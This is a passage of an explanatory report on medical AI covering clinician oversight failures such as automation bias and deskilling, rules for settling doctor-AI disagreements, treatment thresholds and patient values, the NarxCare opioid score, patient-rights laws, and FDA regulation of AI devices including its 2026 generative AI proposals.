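A reader's comment under Prasad's reply makes a related objection to the trials. In a written case, somebody has already checked that the facts are complete and consistent, so the doctor has nothing to correct. Real records are less tidy, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. If this is right, experiments like the one by Goh and colleagues don't test whether doctors notice that the AI is using false information, which is the part of supervision where they have the clearest advantage. The objection is a good one, but it needs the same kind of evidence that the commenter demands of AI, because nobody has shown that busy doctors reliably notice such errors.

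### How supervision fails in practice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they were led to believe came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice cases but wrong for 12 of the 40 cases that followed. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80 percent of the mammograms with a correct suggestion but only about 20 percent of those with a wrong one. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

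The experiment was artificial, because good software would not be wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Still, a wrong suggestion could mislead even those five more than half the time.

Automation bias does not make the pair less accurate than the AI alone, because a doctor who accepts every verdict gets 950 out of 1,000 right, as the AI does. But she catches none of its 50 errors, while her hospital believes that somebody is checking. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts that Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asked him whether it is fair to make a physician the safeguard when the AI was right the last 20 times. Twenty correct verdicts in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they feel. A system that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting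 any 20 cases right, and even one that is right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance.

Emanuel and his co-authors emphasise the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that it appears in about three-quarters of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts. It leads doctors to overrule correct verdicts, which makes a doctor and an AI together less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that warns its doctors to be more sceptical of software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, and could easily make decisions less accurate.

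One popular remedy is to make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this and found that it did not help doctors oversee the system more effectively. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers, who can monitor thousands of cases at once, may be better able to detect malfunctions than a doctor under time pressure.

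The records can be useful even if making them doesn't change the doctor's decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for every case, and examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. In an experiment it describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy advice was right 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the software's result and 69.2 percent afterwards. An average like that could mean that the software changed nobody's mind, or that it corrected some operators and misled as many others. With the full records, a hospital could tell which happened and whether its own doctors clear the 83 percent threshold or its local equivalent.

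Supervision may also get worse with time, because doctors who rely on a machine can lose skill at the task it has taken over. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

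The 19 doctors were all experienced, so a six-point drop within months is worrying. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured only how well doctors worked without the software, so it doesn't show how well they judged the software's suggestions.

If supervisors do lose skill, they will be wrong in an even larger share of their disagreements with the AI. Suppose a doctor's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while the AI's stays at 95. The AI is then right in 89 percent of disagreements instead of 83. Removing the doctor from routine cases would not solve the loss of skill, since she would get even less practice. Some doctors will still need that practice because, as Emanuel accepts, hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline.

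### Who should prevail in a disagreement

Hospitals can adopt rules that fall between letting a doctor overrule the AI on anything and letting nobody overrule it. The table shows how several rules would perform with the same hypothetical doctor and AI system.

| Rule | Patients diagnosed correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own view always prevails | 800 |
| The doctor overrules the AI at random in half of disagreements | 875 |
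| A second doctor, equally accurate and independent, settles each disagreement | 944 |
| The AI always prevails | 950 |
| The doctor overrules the AI only when the older X-ray supports her | 958 |

In *Responsibility, Second Opinions and Peer-Disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) defend a version of the second-doctor rule in which the AI gives the second opinion. If it agrees with the doctor in charge, she goes ahead, and if it doesn't, another doctor gives an opinion. The rule uses doctors' time well, because when the doctor and the AI agree, that is strong evidence that they are right. In the example, they are right about 760 of the 770 patients on whom they agree, so a second doctor needs to see only the other 230.

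Their rule is slightly less accurate than the AI, but it is partly meant to keep a human responsible for the decision. A second doctor who is right 80 percent of the time is still below the 83 percent threshold. A specialist who is right 90 percent of the time would raise the total to 967, so the result depends heavily on whom the hospital calls. The real gain would probably be smaller, because doctors tend to find the same cases hard. The rule suits scans and biopsies, which a hospital can send to a specialist who sees exactly what the first doctor saw, but not an emergency in which no specialist is free.

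Letting the AI have the final say makes sense for a narrow, frequent task when the AI receives nearly all the relevant information and the hospital has checked that the AI is usually right when it disagrees with doctors. Adjusting insulin within fixed limits could qualify. Someone still needs the power to stop the AI when its input is wrong, for example when a glucose reading belongs to another patient.

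The doctor should have the final say when she is more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. She should also have the final say when the software lacks much of the relevant information, as when she examines a confused patient who can't give a history.

Most departments handle a mixture of these cases, so a rule that depends on the reason for the disagreement seems best. If the doctor and the AI have read the same image and she has nothing to add, the department should go with whichever has been right more often in past disagreements, or ask a second reader if it has no such record. If she knows a fact that the software lacks, she should add it and run the software again, or overrule the verdict and write the fact down. This would prevent most random overruling while still allowing her to act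 on the older X-ray. A doctor who is determined to overrule the software can always think of a reason, so the hospital would have to check later how often the stated reasons led to the right answer.

The rule can also account for which mistake is worse. Missing a blood clot usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so a hospital might order the scan if either the doctor or the AI flags a clot. If the accuracy figures of 95 and 80 percent hold for patients with and without clots, at least one of the two will flag 99 percent of patients with a clot, but both will clear only 76 percent of those without one. That trade-off may be good when the next step is a safe, cheap test but terrible when it is surgery.

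None of these rules works when the doctor and the AI agree on the diagnosis but recommend different treatments. One may favour a drug that adds some months of life, and the other a drug with milder side effects. Past accuracy can't show which is better for a particular patient, because that depends partly on what she wants.

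## What a diagnosis does not decide: values and the patient's authority

Two patients with the same diagnosis can reasonably choose different treatments because they may disagree about which benefits are worth which side effects.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they are certain what is wrong. In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it is worthwhile. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, measured on the same scale. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. The gain is larger when

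*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose a well-calibrated AI system gives two women the same 20 percent chance of having an infection. A drug would cure it but may leave their fingertips numb. The first woman puts the benefit at 9 and the harm at 1, so her threshold for treatment is 1/10, or 10 percent, and she should take the drug. The second, a violinist, also puts the benefit at 9 but puts the harm at 4. Her threshold is 4/13, or about 31 percent, so she should not take it. On this scale, taking the drug would gain the first woman 1.0 on average and lose the violinist 1.4.

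In this example, the benefit is 9 for both women. If the violinist would mind the numbness just as much after a cure, her net benefit falls to 6 and her threshold rises to 40 percent. The AI's estimate is equally good for both women, and a more accurate estimate still would not measure how much numb fingers matter to them.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. They derived a lower threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. With a harmless test that has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, testing is best for the first woman if her probability of infection is between about 1 and 50 percent, and for the violinist if it is between about 5 and 80 percent. At 20 percent, both should have the test. Both would take the drug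 after a positive result, which raises the probability to 69 percent, and decline it after a negative one, which lowers it to about 3 percent. So a good test can make a difference in values irrelevant, but the difference matters when there is no such test or when the test itself is risky.

Similar reasoning applies to preventing an illness. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues start from the largest number of people it would be worth treating to prevent one bad event. If that number is *N* and the drug cuts the risk by a fraction *r*, treatment is justified when the patient's risk of that event exceeds 1/(*Nr*). For a drug that prevents a quarter of strokes, this threshold is 8 percent for someone who sets *N* at 50 and 20 percent for someone who sets it at 20.

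The original threshold model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values, according to *the threshold model revisited*, which reformulates it to do so. Software designers can easily make the same omission. A system that reports "treat" has already applied a threshold that somebody else chose. If it reports "20 percent" instead, each woman can apply her own.

### Values built into a ranking

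McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised this problem about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which is no longer on sale. The system used a patient's record to sort treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. McDougall describes this as putting longer life first, which not every patient does. Disease-free survival also differs slightly from length of life, because it ends when the cancer returns, even if the patient lives for years afterwards. Choosing between the two measures is also a value judgement.

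McDougall objects that the ranking used one set of values for everyone and did so covertly, so doctors and patients might think the computer had calculated the right answer. She fears a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role.

One reply is that Watson only gave advice and listed side effects, so a doctor and patient could discuss the options and choose an amber one. McDougall answers that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, not just the discussion of a finished list. This is persuasive when a patient has to ask for a treatment marked red, but less so if the doctor has the expected outcomes of every option and can reorder them with the patient. Doctors' recommendations also contain values that they don't always state, and McDougall accepts that many consultations fall short of shared decision-making.

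McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would ask about a patient's goals and rank the treatments accordingly. A chatbot could ask whether someone cares more about living longer or staying comfortable, but it would also have to change its advice in the right direction and by the right amount, and notice when the patient's priorities changed as the illness progressed. McDougall left open how to build such a system.

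There is little evidence that current systems do this well. The main results of the Swedish, Kenyan and Boston studies don't show whether patients got the treatment that best fitted their goals. In a useful trial, researchers would ask patients about their goals, give some of them advice from a value-flexible system, and check later whether the patients understood their choice and still endorsed it.

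*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that restricting AI to facts and leaving values to people may not remove the problem, since patients may also want to know why a factual output meets the standards it should. But the restriction would help the violinist, who could use a reliable probability without accepting anyone else's view of how much numb fingers matter.

### Deciding on advice that nobody can explain

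Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, are less worried about values built into a system. They say that if its recommendation conflicts with a patient's values, she and her doctor can look for an alternative. Their objection is that doctors can't explain a recommendation to patients if they don't know the reasons for it.

Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A neural network trained on millions of records predicts an aggressive breast cancer more accurately than any human expert. It uses hundreds of variables, and no scientist can explain why they correlate with the disease. It puts Mary's risk at 92 percent. Bjerring and Busch think her doctor is obliged to follow the network because it is the more accurate source. The doctor tells Mary the figure but can't explain why her risk is so high. They conclude that Mary can't understand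 the information well enough to decide rationally, so the doctor can't both defer to the network and share the decision with her.

This seems too strong. To apply the treatment threshold, Mary needs a probability, the likely effects of each option and her own view of those effects. She doesn't need to know how the network arrived at 92 percent, as long as she has good reason to trust it. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can help provide the explainability that autonomy requires.

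But Bjerring and Busch are right that Mary loses something when the network doesn't explain her 92 percent risk. If her doctor knew that a hormone treatment was raising the risk, Mary could stop taking it. Without an explanation, the benefit of treatment is also uncertain, because a drug that prevents most breast cancers may not prevent the kind the network has predicted. To find out, someone would have to test whether the drug helps patients with high scores, since validating the network's predictions would not show that.

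Not every patient wants to share the decision. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge research showing that cancer patients differ in how much they want to be involved. Mary could reasonably ask her doctor to choose for her, but the doctor would still need to know what Mary cares about.

### What doctors and patients are authorities on

Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, usefully divides authority between doctor and patient. The doctor is the authority on what counts as good evidence, how much weight it deserves and how likely an outcome is. The patient is the authority on what she values, and she has evidence about her symptoms that nobody else has. If she says she could not bear to lose the feeling in her fingers, the doctor must accept that as a fact about her. But the doctor may correct her if she says the drug is bound to cause this and trials show that it rarely does.

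When Popowicz suspected that a new mattress had caused his rash, his dermatologist told him to forget about the mattress, and he stopped treating it as evidence of the cause. He thinks accepting a doctor's authority means accepting such instructions about evidence, but it doesn't mean accepting chemotherapy because the doctor favours it.

A violinist who expects numb fingers to ruin her life is expressing a value but also making a prediction. Popowicz notes that people's predictions of their own future feelings are probably quite weak evidence. A doctor can tell her how other musicians coped. She may then lower her rating of the harm from 4 to 2, which would bring her threshold down to about 18 percent and make the drug worth taking. The doctor has legitimately influenced her choice by correcting a prediction, but she still decides how much the predicted outcome matters to her.

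This leaves open the possibility that an AI system could fill the doctor's role. Popowicz allows that if AI systems could do everything he describes, there might not be much need to defer to doctors, though he thinks that is a long way off. A well-validated system could have epistemic authority over the 20 percent figure, but it would have no more authority than a doctor over whether the violinist should accept the risk.

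### When a score replaces the patient's account

NarxCare is software that scores patients' risk of harm from opioid painkillers. More than 20 US states have built it into the databases that track prescriptions of controlled drugs. In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) retells the story of Kathryn, who had severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. A hospital gave her opioids and sent her home a few days later, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her. Kathryn had a high NarxCare score, but nobody had told her that a score was involved. She came to believe that strong medicines for her sick pets had raised it, and she found no way to clear her record.

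Bamboo Health says its NarxCare scores should support medical decisions and never be the sole reason to refuse a drug. Pozzi replies that doctors can't easily ignore the scores, because a doctor who prescribes opioids to a flagged patient may be labelled an overprescriber and could lose her licence. The doctor formally has the final say but has a strong reason to side with the score.

Pozzi calls the result epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack shared concepts that fit their experience, or have concepts imposed on them that don't fit. Pozzi argues that NarxCare causes hermeneutical injustice because, in practice, its score determines what "high risk" means and patients can't contest it.

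She adds, citing the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, that the system is considered effective if doctors write fewer opioid prescriptions, whatever happens to patients' pain. In terms of the treatment threshold, that measure counts no loss when a patient who needed the drug goes without it. Kathryn would have weighed that loss heavily.

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, objects that critics of medical AI often assume epistemic injustice without demonstrating it. A doctor may disbelieve a patient because of automation bias, which is a mistake but needn't involve prejudice. When a patient is less reliable than the software, giving her word less weight is a correct response to the evidence. Hummel suggests that people may be less reliable than software at judging their own addiction risk.

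He nevertheless accepts the charge against NarxCare because of its accuracy problems. In one validation study, patients wrongly flagged by a component of the score were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. One would expect this if a score counts frequent prescriptions as a sign of misuse, since very ill people also need many prescriptions. Still, Hummel seems to relax his own standard. Inaccuracy shows that patients knew something relevant that the score missed, but it doesn't show that prejudice caused anyone to ignore them. This objection applies less to Pozzi's charge, because hermeneutical injustice can result from how a system is set up, even if no individual is prejudiced.

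Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the NarxCare score from documents that Bamboo Health released in 2023. According to these documents, the score is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that experts can normally inspect, and it uses opioid doses and the number of prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used. So the secrecy comes largely from the company's decisions about what to publish, and NarxCare is a poor example of a network too complex to understand. Pozzi, again citing Oliva, also gives a history of sexual abuse and the distance a patient travels as factors, but neither is among the core inputs that Wang and colleagues list.

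Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four flags are right. None of the rebuilt models did better than 0.32. But the company trained its model to predict overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to predict other outcomes, such as starting medication for opioid addiction, in different populations. The company's figure could therefore still be correct, but outsiders can't confirm it from what the company has published. That is a serious weakness in a score that can lead to patients losing their pain relief.

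Regardless of who is better at predicting addiction, a doctor who asked Kathryn would have had better evidence than the score alone, because she knew about her pets and the score apparently didn't account for them. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who asks for urgent help with suicidal thoughts and is sent away because a model, influenced by an old diagnosis, predicts low risk. The patient's report might not settle how urgent her case is, but it is a strong reason to examine her before anyone acts on the prediction.

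### Notice, refusal, human review and choosing the AI

Patients might claim a right to know that AI was used. The case for telling Kathryn is strong, because she couldn't correct a score she had never heard of. The case is weaker for software that sharpens an image or schedules a scan, and patients who are notified about every program in the hospital will probably stop reading the notices. Telling patients matters most when a verdict could affect their care and they may know something that would change that verdict.

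Some US states require health care providers to tell patients about some uses of AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, which includes using it to recommend a treatment from the patient's record. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written. These must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The California law doesn't cover a doctor who privately consults a risk score.

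Telling patients that AI is used in their care does not give them a right to refuse it. Bjerring and Busch mention an argument by Ploug and Holm that patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. Patients can already refuse treatment, but they don't usually choose the equipment a laboratory uses. A hospital could reasonably let a woman opt out of AI-supported screening if it has enough radiologists to read her mammogram without AI. If it doesn't, her refusal may delay other women's results, and a right to opt out becomes harder to defend. Illinois grants a narrow right of this kind in psychotherapy, where a therapist needs written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.

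A right to human review has the same weakness as giving a doctor the final say, because a reviewer with nothing to add may only introduce errors. Review is much more useful when the reviewer learns something new from the patient and has the power to change the decision. Kathryn needed someone who would ask about her prescriptions and could then disregard or correct the score.

European law comes closest to granting this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision relies on health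 data, the article also requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

A doctor usually makes the final decision when medical AI is used, but European data-protection regulators hold that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision may still count as "solely" automated if the doctor routinely approves every output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a score like NarxCare's might fall under Article 22 even when a doctor signs the refusal, though a court might treat medicine differently from credit. In a 2025 case, also about credit, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach an automated decision about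 them, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The disclosure laws in Texas and California give patients no comparable right to contest a doctor's use of AI. Some US states do require a human to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care.

Finally, a patient may trust the AI more than her doctor. She could be right to do so on some questions, and on Popowicz's account she may bring its answer to the consultation as evidence without rejecting the doctor's authority. The doctor should then explain what the AI has missed or reconsider the recommendation. If they still disagree, the patient can refuse the recommended treatment, whether because of the AI's verdict or her own values. But she can't oblige the doctor to prescribe a drug that the doctor believes will harm her, because her right to refuse treatment doesn't entitle her to any treatment she asks for.

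## What a regulator certifies when it authorises a medical AI system

Few doctors and almost no patients can test an AI system themselves, so they rely on a regulator to decide whether a company may sell it. In the United States that regulator is the FDA, which treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The company names an intended use, meaning the task, patients and users the device is for. The FDA generally decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that use.

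"Safe" and "effective" both describe results across many patients. A device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives a significant share of the intended patients a worthwhile result. So the FDA can authorise a system that it knows will be wrong about some people. The authorisation gives a patient and her doctor a reason to take the system's verdict seriously, but they can't tell from it whether the verdict is wrong in her case.

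### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), the first AI system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes. The software then reports either more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with advice to retest in 12 months.

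Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of people who would use it.

Specialist photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each eye and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these on an established scale to set the reference standard. The experts had much more information than the software, which makes this a better test than asking them to label the same photographs. The reference standard was still an expert grading, and the trial did not follow people to find out who lost their sight.

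The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5 percent. Both figures exceeded the goals the researchers had set in advance, which were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

The software therefore raised 65 false alarms and missed 25 people with the disease, and the FDA authorised it knowing this. These errors are tolerable mainly because later examinations can catch them. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, at which a specialist finds nothing serious. A missed case is worse, but the patient should be tested again within a year. The same error rates would be unacceptable in software that sent people straight to laser surgery.

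The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one model of camera. It excluded pregnant women, people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, and anyone previously treated with laser, surgery or injections in the eye. The software does not look for any other disease, so a patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma.

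A clinic that connected a different camera would rely on evidence that the FDA never assessed. Radiology departments face this problem on a large scale. MedTech Dive reported that Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, said the group has 2,000 scanners and no two are the same. He thought it unrealistic to expect one device to work on all of them.

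### Routes to market, and software that needs none

DataGuidance explains that a high-risk device may need premarket approval, the most demanding route to authorisation, while a device of low to moderate risk with no predecessor on the market can go through a process called De Novo. IDx-DR took the De Novo route. Later devices of the same kind can use a third route, 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EyeArt, a rival eye-screening system, reached the market this way in 2020.

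Most AI devices have used the FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already cleared. Companies don't have to prove everything again, but each clearance depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the FDA accepted a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity at each comparison, and every company compared its product with the newest one. If the first device caught 87 percent of cases, the fifth successor could catch only 77 percent, even though each loss had seemed small. The FDA can prevent this by setting fixed performance requirements for the whole category.

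Some software that advises clinicians needs no authorisation, because Congress exempted certain decision support from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency still considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently check the basis of its recommendations.

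The exemption in effect makes the doctor do the checking that the FDA would otherwise do. This is reasonable for a dose calculator that displays its formula, but much less so for a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. The exemption also requires only that a doctor be able to review the advice, and automation bias may lead her to accept it without doing so. A hospital could easily use exempt software whose accuracy nobody has checked.

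Other products escape review because their makers don't present them as medical devices. Commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Yet in one published study, nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, wants more oversight of chatbots however companies market them. His proposal addresses a weakness in the present system, under which review depends much more on what a company says its product is for than on how people use it.

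Updates create a different gap, because the evidence for a device comes from a particular version. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency began accepting such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans suit a company that retrains its own classifier on more scans, but they work less well for a chatbot built on another company's language model, because that company may change the model at any time.

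### The FDA's August 2026 proposals

By autumn 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. None used generative AI, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, mentions what appears to be an exception. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow function from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics and the department may differ only over whether UpDoc's mix of conversation and fixed rules counts as a generative AI device.

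In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designations to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which both draft X-ray findings for a radiologist to review. The designation only speeds up development and review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that it does not mean the FDA has authorised the product. People could easily misread the label that way.

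On 18 August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The agency takes no position on whether existing law would allow the approaches discussed in the paper.

The proposals start from the difficulty of testing chatbots. The FDA has traditionally expected companies to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. A chatbot accepts anything a person can type, so the agency thinks the range may be too large for this kind of testing, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

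The first proposal is a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information without directing the user, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

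Several details of the FDA's approach are sensible. An instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. The FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a conversation can begin with general information and gradually become directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Software that sends everyone to hospital would score badly, because unnecessary visits also do harm.

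In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to an established standard for medical devices that considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to harm someone. That holds only if the oversight catches errors. If a busy doctor approves every order, a supervised system is about as dangerous as an autonomous one, but the grid would put it in a safer column.

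The second proposal is to assess a device's competency using a process loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, not every situation she may meet, and she then works under supervision. The equivalent for software would be a set of benchmarks followed by what the FDA calls clinical confirmation.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. The tests might measure, for example:

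- how soon the software recognises an emergency as a conversation develops;
- whether a user can talk it into tasks outside its intended use;
- whether it expresses false confidence, which would count as a safety failure;
- whether it adjusts doses correctly for weight and kidney function;
- whether its answer changes when someone rephrases the question or speaks a different dialect;
- whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

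Clinical confirmation could take five forms, listed here in order of increasing risk to patients. A company could run the software on old records, or run it in a working clinic while hiding its output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The company could also test the software with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which the FDA says not every device would need.

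Companies would rightly have to test the finished product as they intend to deploy it, not just the language model behind it. Two companies can build on the same model but give it different instructions, reference material and limits on what it may do, so one product may be safe while the other isn't. AMIE's designers, for instance, gave it a particular way of taking a history, so its results are little evidence of how a general chatbot using the same model would perform.

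The company that built the underlying model could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails on medical questions. The FDA could consult this information when reviewing products that use the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA asks what would make the scheme useful given model developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

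For many of these devices, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. A device can match the median clinician and still be worse than half of all clinicians, which matters to a patient whose doctor is in the better half. A device compared with a panel's consensus would be marked down for correcting a mistake that the panel shares. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may also compare a clinician using the device with the device alone. That test is more useful for decision support, since GPT-4's high score on written cases didn't carry over to the doctors who used it in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

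The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before authorisation if the company monitors the device closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

### What doctors, companies and lawyers answered

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Comments closed on 19 October. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which few in the debate would reject. Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more specific. They asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya,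 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

There is good support for the groups' claim about who can evaluate these devices, though they have an obvious interest in moving responsibility to someone else. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said around the time of the agency's 2024 meeting on generative AI that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, believes vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but told MedTech Dive that "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should still vet the tools and use them responsibly.

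The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the largest American business lobby, supports the general idea of the grid but raises three objections. The lobby says the FDA gives no clear way to place a device on the grid, so companies may describe similar products differently. It also says sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products based on the categories rather than the actual risk. Finally, it opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it, and argues that the important factor is whether someone qualified reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

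The first two objections are strong. The third is right that the path from output to action matters, but it supports the Chamber's position less than it seems to. When a patient at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, usually no qualified person reviews the answer before the patient acts on it, and the patient is less able than a doctor to notice a wrong answer.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under present law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the full approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before authorisation fit existing processes and only the monitoring proposals may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also reports concern about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US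 states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates products, and a device that examines and treats patients arguably falls under both kinds of regulation.

These questions may stay open for some time. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre that wrote the paper, has said that its goal is formal guidance. But Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. It adds that the agency has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Meanwhile, companies in a pilot programme called TEMPO can collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

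### Europe, the UK and the World Health Organization

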